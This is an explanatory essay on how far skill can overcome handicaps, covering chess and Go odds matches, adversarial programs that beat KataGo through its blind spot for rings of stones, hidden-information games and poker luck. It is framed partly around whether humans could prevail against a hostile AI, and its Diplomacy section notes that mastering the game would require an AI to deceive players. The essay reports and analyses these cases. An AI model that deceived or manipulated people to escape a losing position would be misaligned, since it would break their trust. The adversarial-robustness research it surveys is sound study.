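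Stockfish assumes its opponent will find the best reply. This makes it a poor odds giver but a good odds receiver, because the extra piece is enough to win without taking risks or relying on Leela to overlook anything. The operators of the queen-for-knight challenge refused to pay the prize to anyone suspected of using an engine.

Tests between engines support this, although they used only knight odds and an early version of the bot. In *LeelaKnightOdds*, Giorgio had Leela play without a knight against Komodo 14.1, which he weakened to a level he estimated at about 2800 in FIDE rapid. He thought Komodo handled the extra knight about as well as a human rated 2500 to 2600. He tried 20 combinations of network, contempt and search, with 100 games for each. Komodo won at least half the games against every combination, and Leela's scores ranged from 15.5% to 42.5%.

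With the newer of the two networks, contempt still raised Leela's score from 20% to 42.5% at the best settings, a gain of about 190 Elo. More search helped much less. Giorgio found that going from 1,000 to 10,000 nodes per move added at most about 50 Elo, and that 100,000 nodes brought no visible improvement in a few dozen games. Leela could therefore exploit the weakened Komodo's mistakes to some extent, but not enough to make up for the knight.

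Giorgio did not test Komodo at full strength, and Leela should do worse there because Komodo would make far fewer mistakes. The later networks and search-contempt would improve Leela's chances against a weakened engine, but they work by predicting the opponent's errors, and a full-strength engine with an extra knight makes very few that matter.

Against a perfect opponent, the largest handicap a player could survive is even smaller. Kaufman believes that White isn't winning if allowed two moves in a row at the start of the game, but is winning with three. He values a knight at much more than two extra moves. If he is right, perfect play can save a position only when the handicap is well short of a knight, whereas Leela can often beat people when it starts without a queen. How large a handicap skill can overcome therefore depends heavily on whether the side with more material has help. Whether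 human defenders would have help against a hostile AI is an open question.

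## Go: handicap stones and the weaknesses of superhuman programs

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid. Stones never move, but a player can capture a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Black moves first, so in an even game White gets about 7.5 points of compensation, called komi.

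In a handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and places two or more stones before White's first move. White usually gets only half a point of komi, which prevents draws. The Go teacher Nate Morse, interviewed by Lantz in *go lives*, counts two stones as one and a half free moves, worth about 18 points. Black would have moved first anyway, so the first stone is worth only the half move White loses without the usual komi, and the second stone adds a whole move.

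Go handicaps give a finer scale than chess pieces do. Handicap stones are all alike, so players can add them one at a time and make smaller adjustments by changing komi. Morse practices against KataGo, a free program and one of the strongest in the world, with 35 extra points in an otherwise normal game. Extra komi changes only the score needed to win, whereas a missing knight or queen changes which kinds of attack are possible. The final score also shows how much of the head start is left, while a checkmate shows only who won.

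### What programs have given professionals

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the era, 4–1 without a handicap. It beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0 the following year. Programs soon started giving professionals two stones. On January 17, 2018, Tencent's program Fine Art gave Ke Jie two stones and won in 77 moves, according to the International Go Federation's *Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones handicap*. In the week after an upgrade on January 10, Fine Art won 30 of 34 two-stone games against professionals. That win rate corresponds to an advantage of about 350 Elo, even after the handicap.

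These were casual online games. Morse says the players get about a minute per move and Fine Art still wins around 90% of the games, slightly less against the very best players. Li Qincheng, a professional, beat Fine Art with a two-stone handicap in November 2018, although a poster in the forum thread *Li Qincheng beats FineArt taking 2 stones in TWT* (2018) warned against concluding much from one game. In December 2019 Lee Sedol beat another program, HanDol, in the first game of an exhibition match. *Human vs AI handicap go* (Smith, 2019) describes his head start as one extra move.

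The most serious test came in July 2026, when KataGo gave two stones to Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, in a three-game match in Seoul. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the prize at 250 million won plus a car. Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't compute during Shin's turns. Many people in the Go world thought even one win would be a success for Shin.

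Shin lost the first game. KataGo made a strange opening move, and he assumed it was trying to exploit him rather than playing its best moves. He defended too much, then overcompensated by starting a fight in the center. He won the second game by 4.5 points after nearly 300 moves. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report from a Guangzhou newspaper, explains that he chose a long, well-known corner sequence to fill the board early and leave KataGo less room to catch up. The game took 4 hours and 50 minutes, so even if KataGo used all its time, Shin averaged over a minute and a half per move.

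Shin won the third game by 11.5 points by avoiding fights and securing territory. He began about 18.5 points ahead, so his lead shrank by only 7 points in roughly 110 moves, or 0.06 per move. KataGo needed to gain about 0.17 per move to catch up. Morse says programs usually beat people through many errors of a fraction of a point, most too small for anyone to notice. He also thinks Shin gave up some of the 7 points on purpose to simplify the position, much as David Smerdon did with his extra knight against Komodo.

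KataGo can probably do better than it did in this match. Morse believes the operators turned down some of the features that help it play handicap games, although one of those features seemed to produce the strange opening move. Next year the sponsors may turn these features up and let KataGo compute during Shin's turns.

Some players estimate that KataGo could give the best professionals three or four stones and have an even game. No formal match supports this, but some informal results suggest it. In the forum thread *Have the new AI-inspired patterns influenced the way handicap games are played?*, a user reports that a player called Yoonyoung lost every game of a video series against KataGo, mostly with three stones, while the professional Choi Cheolhan won with two. In 2017, two Fine Art accounts won just over 52% of nearly 3,000 games while giving two to four stones, according to *FineArt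 on FoxGo server (almost) unbeatable* (2017). But the opponents held the server's 9-dan rank, which is not a professional rank, and the win rate combines all the handicaps.

Before AlphaGo, people often said that a top professional would need about three stones against a perfect player, which may have been a good guess. Morse is confident that a perfect player would gain less than one full stone (about 14 points) against KataGo. If Shin and KataGo are about even at two stones, which is one and a half free moves, then adding one more free move for perfect play gives two and a half, or a three-stone handicap.

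Both parts of this estimate are uncertain. Three games are weak evidence of Shin's true break-even handicap, and professionals do much worse in fast games. Morse judges KataGo's distance from perfection partly by how narrowly the best programs beat each other, but programs trained in similar ways could share mistakes that none of them exploit.

### Training with unequal search

KataGo learns by playing against itself and uses a tree search similar to Leela's, in which each simulated continuation is called a playout. In some training games, one side gets up to eight times as many playouts as the other, and the network receives this imbalance as an input on both sides' turns. The side with more playouts learns to seek positions where a shallow search goes wrong, while the other side learns to prefer simple positions.

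In the forum thread *KataGo new run* (2020), KataGo's developer, David Wu, explains that the weaker side always plays to win, but with less search. In a real handicap game, nobody limits the opponent's search, but the network plays as if its own search were larger. Morse says the program uses the size of the handicap to work out how large an advantage in playouts would make the game fair, then plays as if it had that advantage.

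Both sides use the same network, so the stronger side cannot rely on one particular trick. If it finds a trap that the weaker side falls into, the network trains on those games and the weaker side learns to avoid the trap. The stronger side can keep its advantage only with more general methods, such as making positions so complicated that extra search matters. Leela's odds networks, by contrast, learned from imitations of human players and can aim at specific human mistakes.

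KataGo's method should therefore work against many kinds of opponent, but a professional differs from a copy of KataGo with fewer playouts. The corner sequence in Shin's second game is extremely hard to work out at the board, so it might defeat a program with little search. Shin had memorized the answers, partly from studying KataGo. Training against copies with fewer playouts includes no opponent who has memorized a position but would struggle to calculate it.

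Self-play training leaves another gap because the network learns to counter a trick only after one side has found it. If neither side tries a certain strategy, both can misjudge the resulting positions for millions of games without losing any points as a result.

### Weak programs that beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such errors by training programs, called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo. Each adversary started with a random network and played against fixed copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it started winning. It learned only from its own moves, so it did not learn to imitate KataGo. When searching for a move, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

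The first successful adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules in use. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

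They repeated the process against the corrected version and found a more serious attack. The new adversary leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. KataGo's network badly misjudges whether such a ring is safe. It typically gives KataGo a 99% chance of winning for most of the game, and its estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, too late to prevent it.

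This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 nodes per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 82% of 50 games at a million nodes per move and 72% of 50 at ten million, a search that would take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The adversary searched only 600 nodes per move, and training it took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

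The adversary is bad at Go and loses to human amateurs. Its 97.3% score would put it about 620 points above KataGo under the rating formula, while its losses to amateurs would put it thousands of places below any professional. No single rating can describe both results. Ratings summarize how a player does against the usual opponents, so a large average advantage can hide a weakness that none of those opponents has tried to exploit.

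People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned it from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine stones, a head start worth over 100 points at Morse's rate. With nine stones, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

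KataGo could not give a professional anything close to nine stones. Pelrine, whose general skill at Go was far below KataGo's, overcame that handicap because he knew about one error by KataGo that would decide the game. The ring attack therefore shows how much specific knowledge of an opponent can be worth, not how large a handicap general skill can overcome.

The same weakness appeared in other programs. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, a Go program, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program. Human players, who could adapt the attack to each opponent, also used it to beat several top programs, including Fine Art.

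### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes an earlier use of this method, in which KataGo trained from positions in a famous Go problem. It also lists blind spots for unusual shapes among the weaknesses of modern programs. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched only 32 nodes per move. After more training, the adversary won 47% of its games against KataGo searching 4,096 nodes per move, using a slightly different version of the ring.

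Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs to KataGo and trained new adversaries against each. KataGo's developers had already made the first repair by adding attack positions to its training. For the second, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer and trained it from scratch.

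| Repair | Attack | Nodes per move for the defender | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training (December 2023 version) | Two-stone "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| The same | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions in training (May 2024 version) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring, by the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | Ring, by a newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
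| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack works differently. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. Training that adversary took 6% of the compute used for the version of KataGo it beat. The repairs made attacks harder. The new adversary won 81% of its games against the nine-round version, but only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 nodes.

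The transformer result suggests that KataGo's original type of network did not cause the problem. Tseng and colleagues think training by self-play is a likely cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore these positions.

They also found that defending against any one known attack took little compute. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders. But the defender had to resist every possible version of the ring, because an attacker needed to find only one that worked. A human expert could reproduce several of the new attacks, and people find the different versions about equally easy to stop.

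However, the attackers had an important advantage because they could test as many moves as they liked on a fixed copy of KataGo, which couldn't learn from its losses during the attack. Pelrine did not need this access himself, but he learned from an adversary that had it.

In 2026 Morse told Lantz that the obvious ring attacks no longer work and played no part in Shin's victory. He believes KataGo misjudges many other kinds of position, which people could learn to recognize, though not as easily as the ring. The 2023 and 2024 versions of KataGo could also stop the original attack, but both lost to adversaries trained specifically against them.

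## Games of hidden information

In chess and Go, a player who is far enough behind has no chance against a perfect opponent. In poker and Stratego, some cards or pieces are hidden, so even a perfect player has to guess and will sometimes guess wrong. A player who is behind may therefore have some chance even against a perfect opponent.

To guess well, a player needs beliefs, which are probabilities for everything the opponent might hold, given the opponent's actions so far. An opponent who bets only with strong cards is easy to read, because every bet reveals that the cards are strong. A good player therefore acts unpredictably and sometimes bluffs, betting with weak cards as if they were strong. Bluffing all the time doesn't work either. Brown and Sandholm (2018) point out in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that the value of an action in poker depends on how often the player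 takes it.

### How often to bluff

Suppose two poker players have $100 in the pot and one round of betting left. The first player, the bettor, is equally likely to have a hand that is sure to win or one that is sure to lose, and only the bettor knows which. The bettor can check, in which case both players show their cards, or bet $100. If the bettor bets, the second player, the caller, can fold and give up the pot, or pay $100 to see the cards.

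Let b be the share of bets that are bluffs. A caller who pays wins $200 (the pot and the bet) against a bluff and loses $100 otherwise, so

average gain from calling = 200b − 100(1 − b) = 300b − 100

This is zero when b = 1/3, so the caller does equally well by calling or folding. If b is lower, the caller should always fold, and if it is higher, the caller should always call. The bettor always bets the winning hands, so bluffing with half of the losing hands makes b equal to 1/3.

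The caller also has to mix calls and folds. A bluff gains $100 if the caller folds and loses $100 if the caller calls, so calling half the time gives bluffs an average gain of zero.

| Bettor's plan for losing hands | Caller's best reply | Bettor's average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Never bluff | Always fold | $50 |
| Bluff half the time | Any | $75 |
| Always bluff | Always call | $50 |

If the players' cards were face up, the bettor would win the pot half the time and collect $50 on average. Hiding the cards is therefore worth $25 to a bettor who bluffs at the right rate. It is worth nothing if the bettor always bluffs or never bluffs and the caller has noticed.

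Even the most skilled caller can't get more than $25 of the pot on average against the middle plan. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, explain that a player who follows an equilibrium strategy in a two-player game won't lose on average, provided that the rules favor neither side or the players take turns in each seat. A player with a handicap doesn't have this guarantee and, as in chess, may need the opponent to make mistakes to come out ahead.

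Exploitative play can profit more from those mistakes. Against a caller who folds 70% of the time, each bluff gains $40 on average, and a bettor who always bluffs averages $85 rather than $75. If the caller catches on and starts calling every time, the bettor's average drops to $50.

### From self-play to search

Brown and Sandholm's poker programs, Libratus and Pluribus, learned how often to take each action by playing against themselves, using a method called counterfactual regret minimization. After each practice hand, the program calculates how much better or worse it would have done with each alternative and adds the difference to a running total for that action, called its regret. It then chooses actions with higher regret more often.

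In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program that throws rock and loses to paper would have scored 1 point more with paper, which ties, and 2 points more with scissors, which wins. In the simplest version of the method, it next throws scissors with probability two thirds and paper with probability one third. Its opponent, another copy of the program, adjusts in the same way. Their choices keep shifting, but in two-player games like this one, their average play over many rounds approaches an equilibrium.

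No-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, is too large to practice in full. The two-player version has about 10^161 decision points. The programs therefore treat similar bets and similar hands as identical during practice, which gives them a rough strategy for the whole game. In a real hand, they search for a better strategy for the situation they have reached.

Searching is harder in poker than in chess because the value of a bet with one hand depends on how the player would play other hands. If a player bets only with the best possible hand, opponents will always fold and the hand will win very little. Pluribus first works out a balanced plan for every hand it could be holding, then plays the action for the hand it has.

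A poker program can simplify its calculations by assuming that its opponent will follow the strategy the program learned in practice. Brown and Sandholm tested this shortcut on small versions of poker by calculating how much a perfect opponent could win from the program, in thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet at the start) per hand. In one version, the shortcut raised the possible loss from 41 to 397, while a method that allowed for any opponent strategy reduced it to 10. In another, the shortcut worked better than the safer method, so its risk depends on the game.

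A hold'em player has one of only 1,326 possible hands, but larger games need other ways to handle beliefs. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) presents Obscuro, a program for Fog of War chess. In this game, players see only the squares their own pieces could move to, and they win by capturing the enemy king. Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen, about 17,000 on average. It picks at most a few hundred of these at random, computes an approximate equilibrium for them and searches deeper while it has time. It scores positions with Stockfish 14, the same engine that titotal beat at queen odds.

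In Stratego, the pieces can be arranged in more than 10^33 ways, far too many to list. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to guess the hidden pieces from the play so far. Before each move, their program, Ataraxos, uses these guesses to fill in the hidden pieces in many different ways. It plays out the candidate moves on each version of the board and becomes more likely to choose those that do well.

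Some programs play without any search. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes one trained for Generals.io, an online war game in which players see only their own territory and the squares next to it. To win, a player must find and capture the enemy's base, called the general. One part of the program's neural network seemed to track where the enemy general might be. After the two armies had met, but before the program had seen the general, this part focused on the correct 3×3 block of squares 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. The researchers could not tell whether the program used this information to choose its moves.

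### Matches from a level start

All of these programs have beaten leading human players. None of them started with fewer chips, pieces or units than its opponents.

| Program | Opponent | Amount of play | Result for the program | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus | Four professionals, one at a time | 120,000 hands | +147 thousandths of a big blind per hand | Brown and Sandholm |
| Pluribus | Five professionals at the same table | 10,000 hands | +48 | Brown and Sandholm |
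| Five copies of Pluribus | One professional at the same table | 10,000 hands | +32 | Brown and Sandholm |
| Obscuro | Players rated 1450–2006 | 100 games | 97–3 | Zhang and Sandholm |
| Obscuro | The top-ranked player | 20 games | 16–4 | Zhang and Sandholm |
| Ataraxos | Pim Niemeijer | 20 games | 15 wins, 4 draws, 1 loss | Sokota and colleagues |
| Ataraxos | Visitors to the world championship | 40 games | 38–2 | Sokota and colleagues |
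| Generals.io program | Mithraaaa | 256 games | 189–67 | Straka and colleagues |
| Generals.io program | shimatetsu | 50 games | 32–18 | Straka and colleagues |

Libratus played its match over 20 days in January 2017. The four professionals shared a $200,000 prize pool, $120,000 of which depended on their results. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* reports that the program finished $1,766,250 in chips ahead, or nearly $15 a hand. In the version of the game that Libratus was built for, both players start every hand with $20,000 in chips. Earlier losses therefore never leave a player with a smaller stack, so the match could not test recovery from a chip deficit.

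The professionals looked for weaknesses in Libratus, especially by betting unusual amounts. Each night Libratus computed better responses to some of the bet sizes they had used most. It did little to exploit the professionals' mistakes, since doing so would have made its own play easier to exploit.

In 2019 Pluribus extended these methods to six players. Thirteen professionals took turns filling the other five seats over 12 days. In a second experiment, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program. The copies had no information about their opponents' identities and could not collude against the human. The standard errors for the two experiments were 25 and 15 thousandths of a big blind, so the size of Pluribus's advantage is uncertain even after the researchers corrected for some of the luck in the cards.

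With more than two players, equilibrium play no longer guarantees against losing, because each player may follow a different equilibrium and the combination may not be an equilibrium itself. Pluribus therefore had to be judged by whether it won. Computing its basic strategy would have cost about $144 on rented computers.

In the Obscuro matches, each side had three minutes plus two seconds a move, and Obscuro ran on an ordinary desktop computer. Its 80% score against the top-ranked player corresponds to an advantage of 241 Elo. The player had a night to study the first ten games before playing the other ten. More thinking time helps Obscuro, but with diminishing returns. In games against itself, doubling the time per move from a sixteenth to an eighth of a second added about 45 Elo, while doubling it from 8 to 16 seconds added only 16 Elo.

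Programs took longer to reach expert level at Stratego, in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, including a flag that the opponent must capture. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players learn what the two pieces are, and the lower-ranked one usually leaves the board. Google DeepMind (2022) reported that its program DeepNash had reached an all-time top-three ranking on Gravon, the largest online Stratego site, but the best humans remained ahead.

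Ataraxos passed them in 2025. Its opponent, Niemeijer, has won four world championships and been ranked first for more than 600 weeks. Niemeijer received $1,000 to take part, plus $100 per win and $50 per draw, and spread the games over three weeks to allow time to prepare. Ataraxos averaged about 1.3 seconds a move. It also won all four of its 50-game series in Barrage, a shorter version with eight pieces per side, against three of the four top-ranked players.

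Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt during the series and could look for its weaknesses from one game to the next. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for the program. This is the closest any of these matches came to a handicap, but Ataraxos still had all its pieces.

The newest result is from Generals.io. A program trained for seven days on four graphics processors, then played on the public ladder for two months in 2026 and finished first in all ten weekly standings. It also beat Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as the best player ever, 189–67. Each player begins with one general and has at least one neutral castle nearby, which they can capture to produce more troops.

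These matches show that programs can make better decisions under uncertainty than the best people. They don't give a break-even handicap like the ones for chess, because the programs played without a handicap.

### Coming back from behind in the fog

Individual games suggest how concealment can make up for missing material. In one game against the top-ranked Fog of War player, Obscuro was losing and down a knight or bishop. It moved its queen around the edge of the board, where the opponent couldn't see it, and attacked the enemy king, leaving its own king undefended. Obscuro won, though Zhang and Sandholm note that the opponent could easily have defended or counterattacked if they had known what was happening.

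That attack depended on the opponent guessing wrong, but another position from Obscuro's games shows that concealment can help even against a perfect player. White is slightly behind in material and gives up a rook to draw out the black king. White can then attack the king with a bishop from either of two squares. Black can't see which one White will choose, so by picking at random White captures the king half the time, whatever Black does. If the attack fails, White is three points behind and will probably lose.

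Unlike the traps Leela sets in ordinary chess, this one may leave Black no way to avoid the risk. An equilibrium player who is behind will therefore take chances like this without a model of the opponent. Against a weak opponent, an exploitative player might do better by declining the gamble and trying to win the endgame slowly.

Fog of war in chess makes it possible to win with a lone king, by capturing the other king. If one king is in a corner and the other is close by, the player with the nearby king, if it is their move, can win at least half the time by choosing among a few squares at random.

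In Stratego, players can also gain an advantage by learning more about the enemy's pieces than the enemy knows about theirs, even when they have fewer pieces, according to Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego*. Suppose a player has a piece of rank 8 next to two unknown enemy pieces, one of rank 7 and one of rank 9. Attacking one at random captures the 7 half the time and loses the 8 the other half. A player who already knows which is which can take the 7 safely. However, players usually have to reveal information to gain this knowledge, because a battle also shows the opponent what the attacking piece was.

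In Generals.io, a small early lead tends to grow because captured land produces more troops. But a player who is behind can still send an army around the enemy through the fog and capture an undefended general. The army only has to outnumber the troops on the general's square, so the attack can succeed even if the enemy has more troops overall. A public scoreboard shows both players' total troops, so only the troops' positions are secret. The game is not evidence that anyone could keep preparations that secret in a real conflict.

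### Does hidden information favor the better player?

Concealment helps a player who has less material, but it can also protect a less skilled one, so the two effects oppose each other when a strong player gives odds.

Sokota and colleagues give some reasons to expect hidden information to protect the less skilled player. Playing Stratego well requires a lot of randomness, so competent players beat top players more often than in chess. They also warn that randomness can make the difference between two players look smaller than their results against a third player would predict, which makes Elo ratings less reliable in Stratego.

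Obscuro can lose in two moves. As Black, it sometimes plays an opening that leaves its king exposed to an early queen attack it can't see. Guarding against that attack every time would hurt its results in other games more than it helped, so an occasional quick loss is probably part of good play. Any beginner who happens to make the right moves can win this way. Zhang and Sandholm say that most of Obscuro's games, including most of those against the top-ranked player, were decided when one side lost material because it didn't know where the enemy pieces were.

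The Generals.io program, rated well over 100 on the site's scale, lost 40 of its 346 games (about 12%) against people rated below 80. It won 70% of its games against players rated 100 or more. Its results against the two best humans correspond to advantages of about 180 and 100 Elo, while Ataraxos's result corresponds to about 300. In ordinary chess, the ratings titotal used put Stockfish nearly 700 points above Carlsen. The smaller gaps are consistent with hidden information protecting weaker players, but another explanation is that these programs may be further from perfect play than Stockfish is.

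There is also evidence that hidden information gives skill more ways to affect the result. Strong players have to form accurate beliefs, choose which risks to take and keep their own plans hard to read, skills that matter little when everything is visible. Zhang and Sandholm argue that better Fog of War players are better at forcing opponents into risky situations while limiting their own losses. Max Roelofs, a former Stratego world championship finalist, says results between top humans are extremely close because everybody has to take risks. Ataraxos nevertheless scored 85% against the best of them, which suggests that risk doesn't keep a match close when one side is much better at judging it.

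Hidden information also gives a weak player little protection when the difference in skill is large enough. Obscuro could lose by accident, but it won 97 of its 100 games against ordinary players and all 1,000 games against a program that moved at random.

Moving first, a small head start, seems to be worth slightly more in Fog of War chess than in ordinary chess. When Obscuro played 10,000 games against itself, White scored 57.5%, compared with about 55% in ordinary chess, which makes the first move worth about 52 Elo rather than 35. But Zhang and Sandholm think the difference comes from a particular weakness in Black's opening position, so hidden information may not make a missing piece matter more.

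A better test would have Obscuro play without a knight or rook against people of different strengths, then compare its break-even ratings with Leela's. The result would include both effects. The comparison would still need some care, because Obscuro doesn't try to exploit human mistakes and Leela's odds networks do.

### Alliances in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a power on a map of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, write down their moves and reveal them all at once. Everyone can see the armies and fleets, but nobody knows what the others have agreed or whether they will keep their promises.

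All units in Diplomacy are equally strong, so a unit needs support from another to push out an enemy unit. The supporting unit may belong to a different player. Suppose one player has six units and two neighbors have four each. Either neighbor would probably lose alone, but together they have eight units. Each must trust the other not to change sides, and the leader will try to persuade one of them to do so. Alliances can make up for a large material disadvantage or make a leading player lose. Poker and Stratego have no similar alliances, because one player's gains are the others' losses, and a two-player game has nobody to ally with.

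Diplomacy is also zero-sum, but it has seven players, so two can gain together at the expense of the rest. Six-player poker would allow this too if its rules didn't forbid teaming up.

In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, a program that negotiates using a language model and chooses moves using a planning system. Meta reported that Cicero scored more than twice the human average across 40 anonymous online games, and ranked in the top 10% of people who had played more than one game. Cicero began each game with about as many units as its rivals. The score doesn't show whether Cicero won by making better moves or by persuading people to help it.

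In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) confirmed that Cicero wins most games but concluded that people were still better at communication and persuasion. They argued that to master the game, Cicero would have to keep its messages consistent with its moves and use communication to persuade, deceive and negotiate. Cicero's success therefore seems to have come mostly from strategy, which makes it weak evidence that a program could use persuasion to escape from a bad position.

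Newer studies test general-purpose language models with no special training in Diplomacy. In the benchmark from *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), the tested model plays France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. Each tested model plays 20 games with three rounds of negotiation, and larger models generally score higher.

The two best models were OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2. Without negotiation, o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2, a statistically significant lead (p = 0.021). With negotiation, the lead was only 0.65 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.79). The paper suggests that o3 plays more strongly when it has no agreements to honor. If so, negotiation can reduce a better strategist's advantage. But 20 games per model is a small sample, the two models never played each other, and both are now well behind the best available models.

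*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) points out that many studies of language models in Diplomacy focus on final results and give little attention to the negotiations. Final results alone can't show how often a losing model recovered by persuading a stronger player to help.

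## Games of chance: how luck limits a better player

Nobody can control the cards or the dice, so in games of chance even a much better player can lose for a long time. A player who starts with fewer chips is especially vulnerable, because a run of bad luck can end the contest before the difference in skill shows.

### How long skill takes to show in poker

Poker players usually state their results in big blinds won per 100 hands. Suppose a player wins 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 90. About two thirds of 100-hand stretches end within 90 big blinds of that average, so the player will often be down 50 or 80 big blinds after 100 hands.

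Over many hands, the expected lead grows faster than the effect of luck. After n stretches of 100 hands the expected lead is 5n, but the standard deviation is only 90√n, because good and bad runs partly cancel out. If the average gain per stretch is μ and the standard deviation is σ, the expected lead reaches z standard deviations when

μn = zσ√n, so n = (zσ/μ)²

For a two-sigma lead, z is 2 and n is (2 × 90 / 5)² = 1,296 stretches of 100 hands, or about 130,000 hands. Even then, the better player has a 2% chance of being behind. At one table and 60 to 80 hands an hour, playing that many hands takes roughly 1,600 to 2,200 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

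Doubling the edge cuts the number of hands needed to a quarter, because the formula squares the edge. Libratus won 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands against its professional opponents. With the same standard deviation, an edge of that size would require only about 15,000 hands.

Real players' results suggest that 5 and 90 are reasonable figures. Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015), in *Beyond Chance*, analyzed a year of online no-limit hold'em, a total of 456 million hands if each hand is counted once for every player in it. The players in the top tenth for the first six months had won about 33 big blinds per 100 hands, before the site's commission. In the next six months they won only 5.1, so most of their earlier profit was luck.

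The researchers also compared the best and worst 1% of players from the first period by repeatedly drawing random hands that each group played in the second period. On average, the best players won 21.2 more big blinds per 100 hands. The results imply a standard deviation of about 86 for each player.

| Hands played | Chance of being behind with an edge of 5 and a standard deviation of 90 | Chance that the best 1% are behind the worst 1% |
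|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 47% |
| 100 | 48% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 43% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 29% | 4% |
| 100,000 | 4% | – |

The two groups mostly played against other people, and skill should show sooner if they played each other. But drawing hands at random removes any streaks of good or bad play, which could make luck look less important than it is.

The problem is even harder for players who don't know their own edge. Entropic Thoughts' *Computing Poker Win Rate From Sessions* analyzes four sessions totaling 145 hands. The player won about 25 big blinds per 100 hands, but the standard error was 178, so the result is almost no evidence about the player's skill.

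### Backgammon

In backgammon, two players race their pieces around a board, and dice determine how far the pieces can move. Both players see everything, so the dice are the only source of luck. Each game is worth one or more points, and the first player to reach an agreed total wins the match.

In July 1979 the world backgammon champion, Luigi Villa, lost an exhibition match to a computer program by 7 points to 1. It was the first time a program had beaten a world champion at a recognized intellectual game. But Berliner, who developed the program, concluded from the games that Villa was the better player (*Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion*, 1980). The program made at least eight doubtful or bad moves, but only one came in a position where it could do much harm, and the program had somewhat better dice rolls.

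Berliner estimated that a good intermediate backgammon player has about a one-in-three chance of beating a world-class player in a seven-point match. In chess, a player with an expected score of one third is only about 120 Elo points weaker than the opponent. According to *Skill v luck in determining backgammon winners* (freerangestats.info, 2016), a master beats a beginner in about 75% of one-point matches and nearly all matches to 11 points or more.

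The same analysis covers about 650 matches by one player. Software estimated how much each roll helped and how much each mistake hurt. A model that used only the luck of the dice identified the winner 97.9% of the time, while one that used only the difference in error rates was right 65.0% of the time. Luck mattered so much partly because the opponents were often of similar strength. It would explain less in matches between masters and beginners.

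Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2017), in *Measuring Skill and Chance in Games*, compared several games by calculating Elo ratings from large sets of results. They also calculated how often a player beats someone one standard deviation weaker, and how many matches it takes for the better player to have a 75% chance of winning more than half of them. The figures below are for players with at least 100 matches.

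| Game | Better player's expected score | Matches needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player poker tournaments | 54.4% | 59 |
| Backgammon | 55.2% | 43 |
| Chess | 74.7% | 3 |

The sample-size formula gives the same answer for poker. With an edge of 0.044 wins per match, a standard deviation of about 0.5, and z = 0.674 for a 75% chance, n is about 59 matches. Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker*, a summary of the paper's published version, gives the number as about a hundred. With occasional players included, the better poker player won only 50.9% of the time and needed 1,405 matches for a 75% chance. But the ratings of people who have played only a few matches have not spread out much, so this result probably understates the role of skill.

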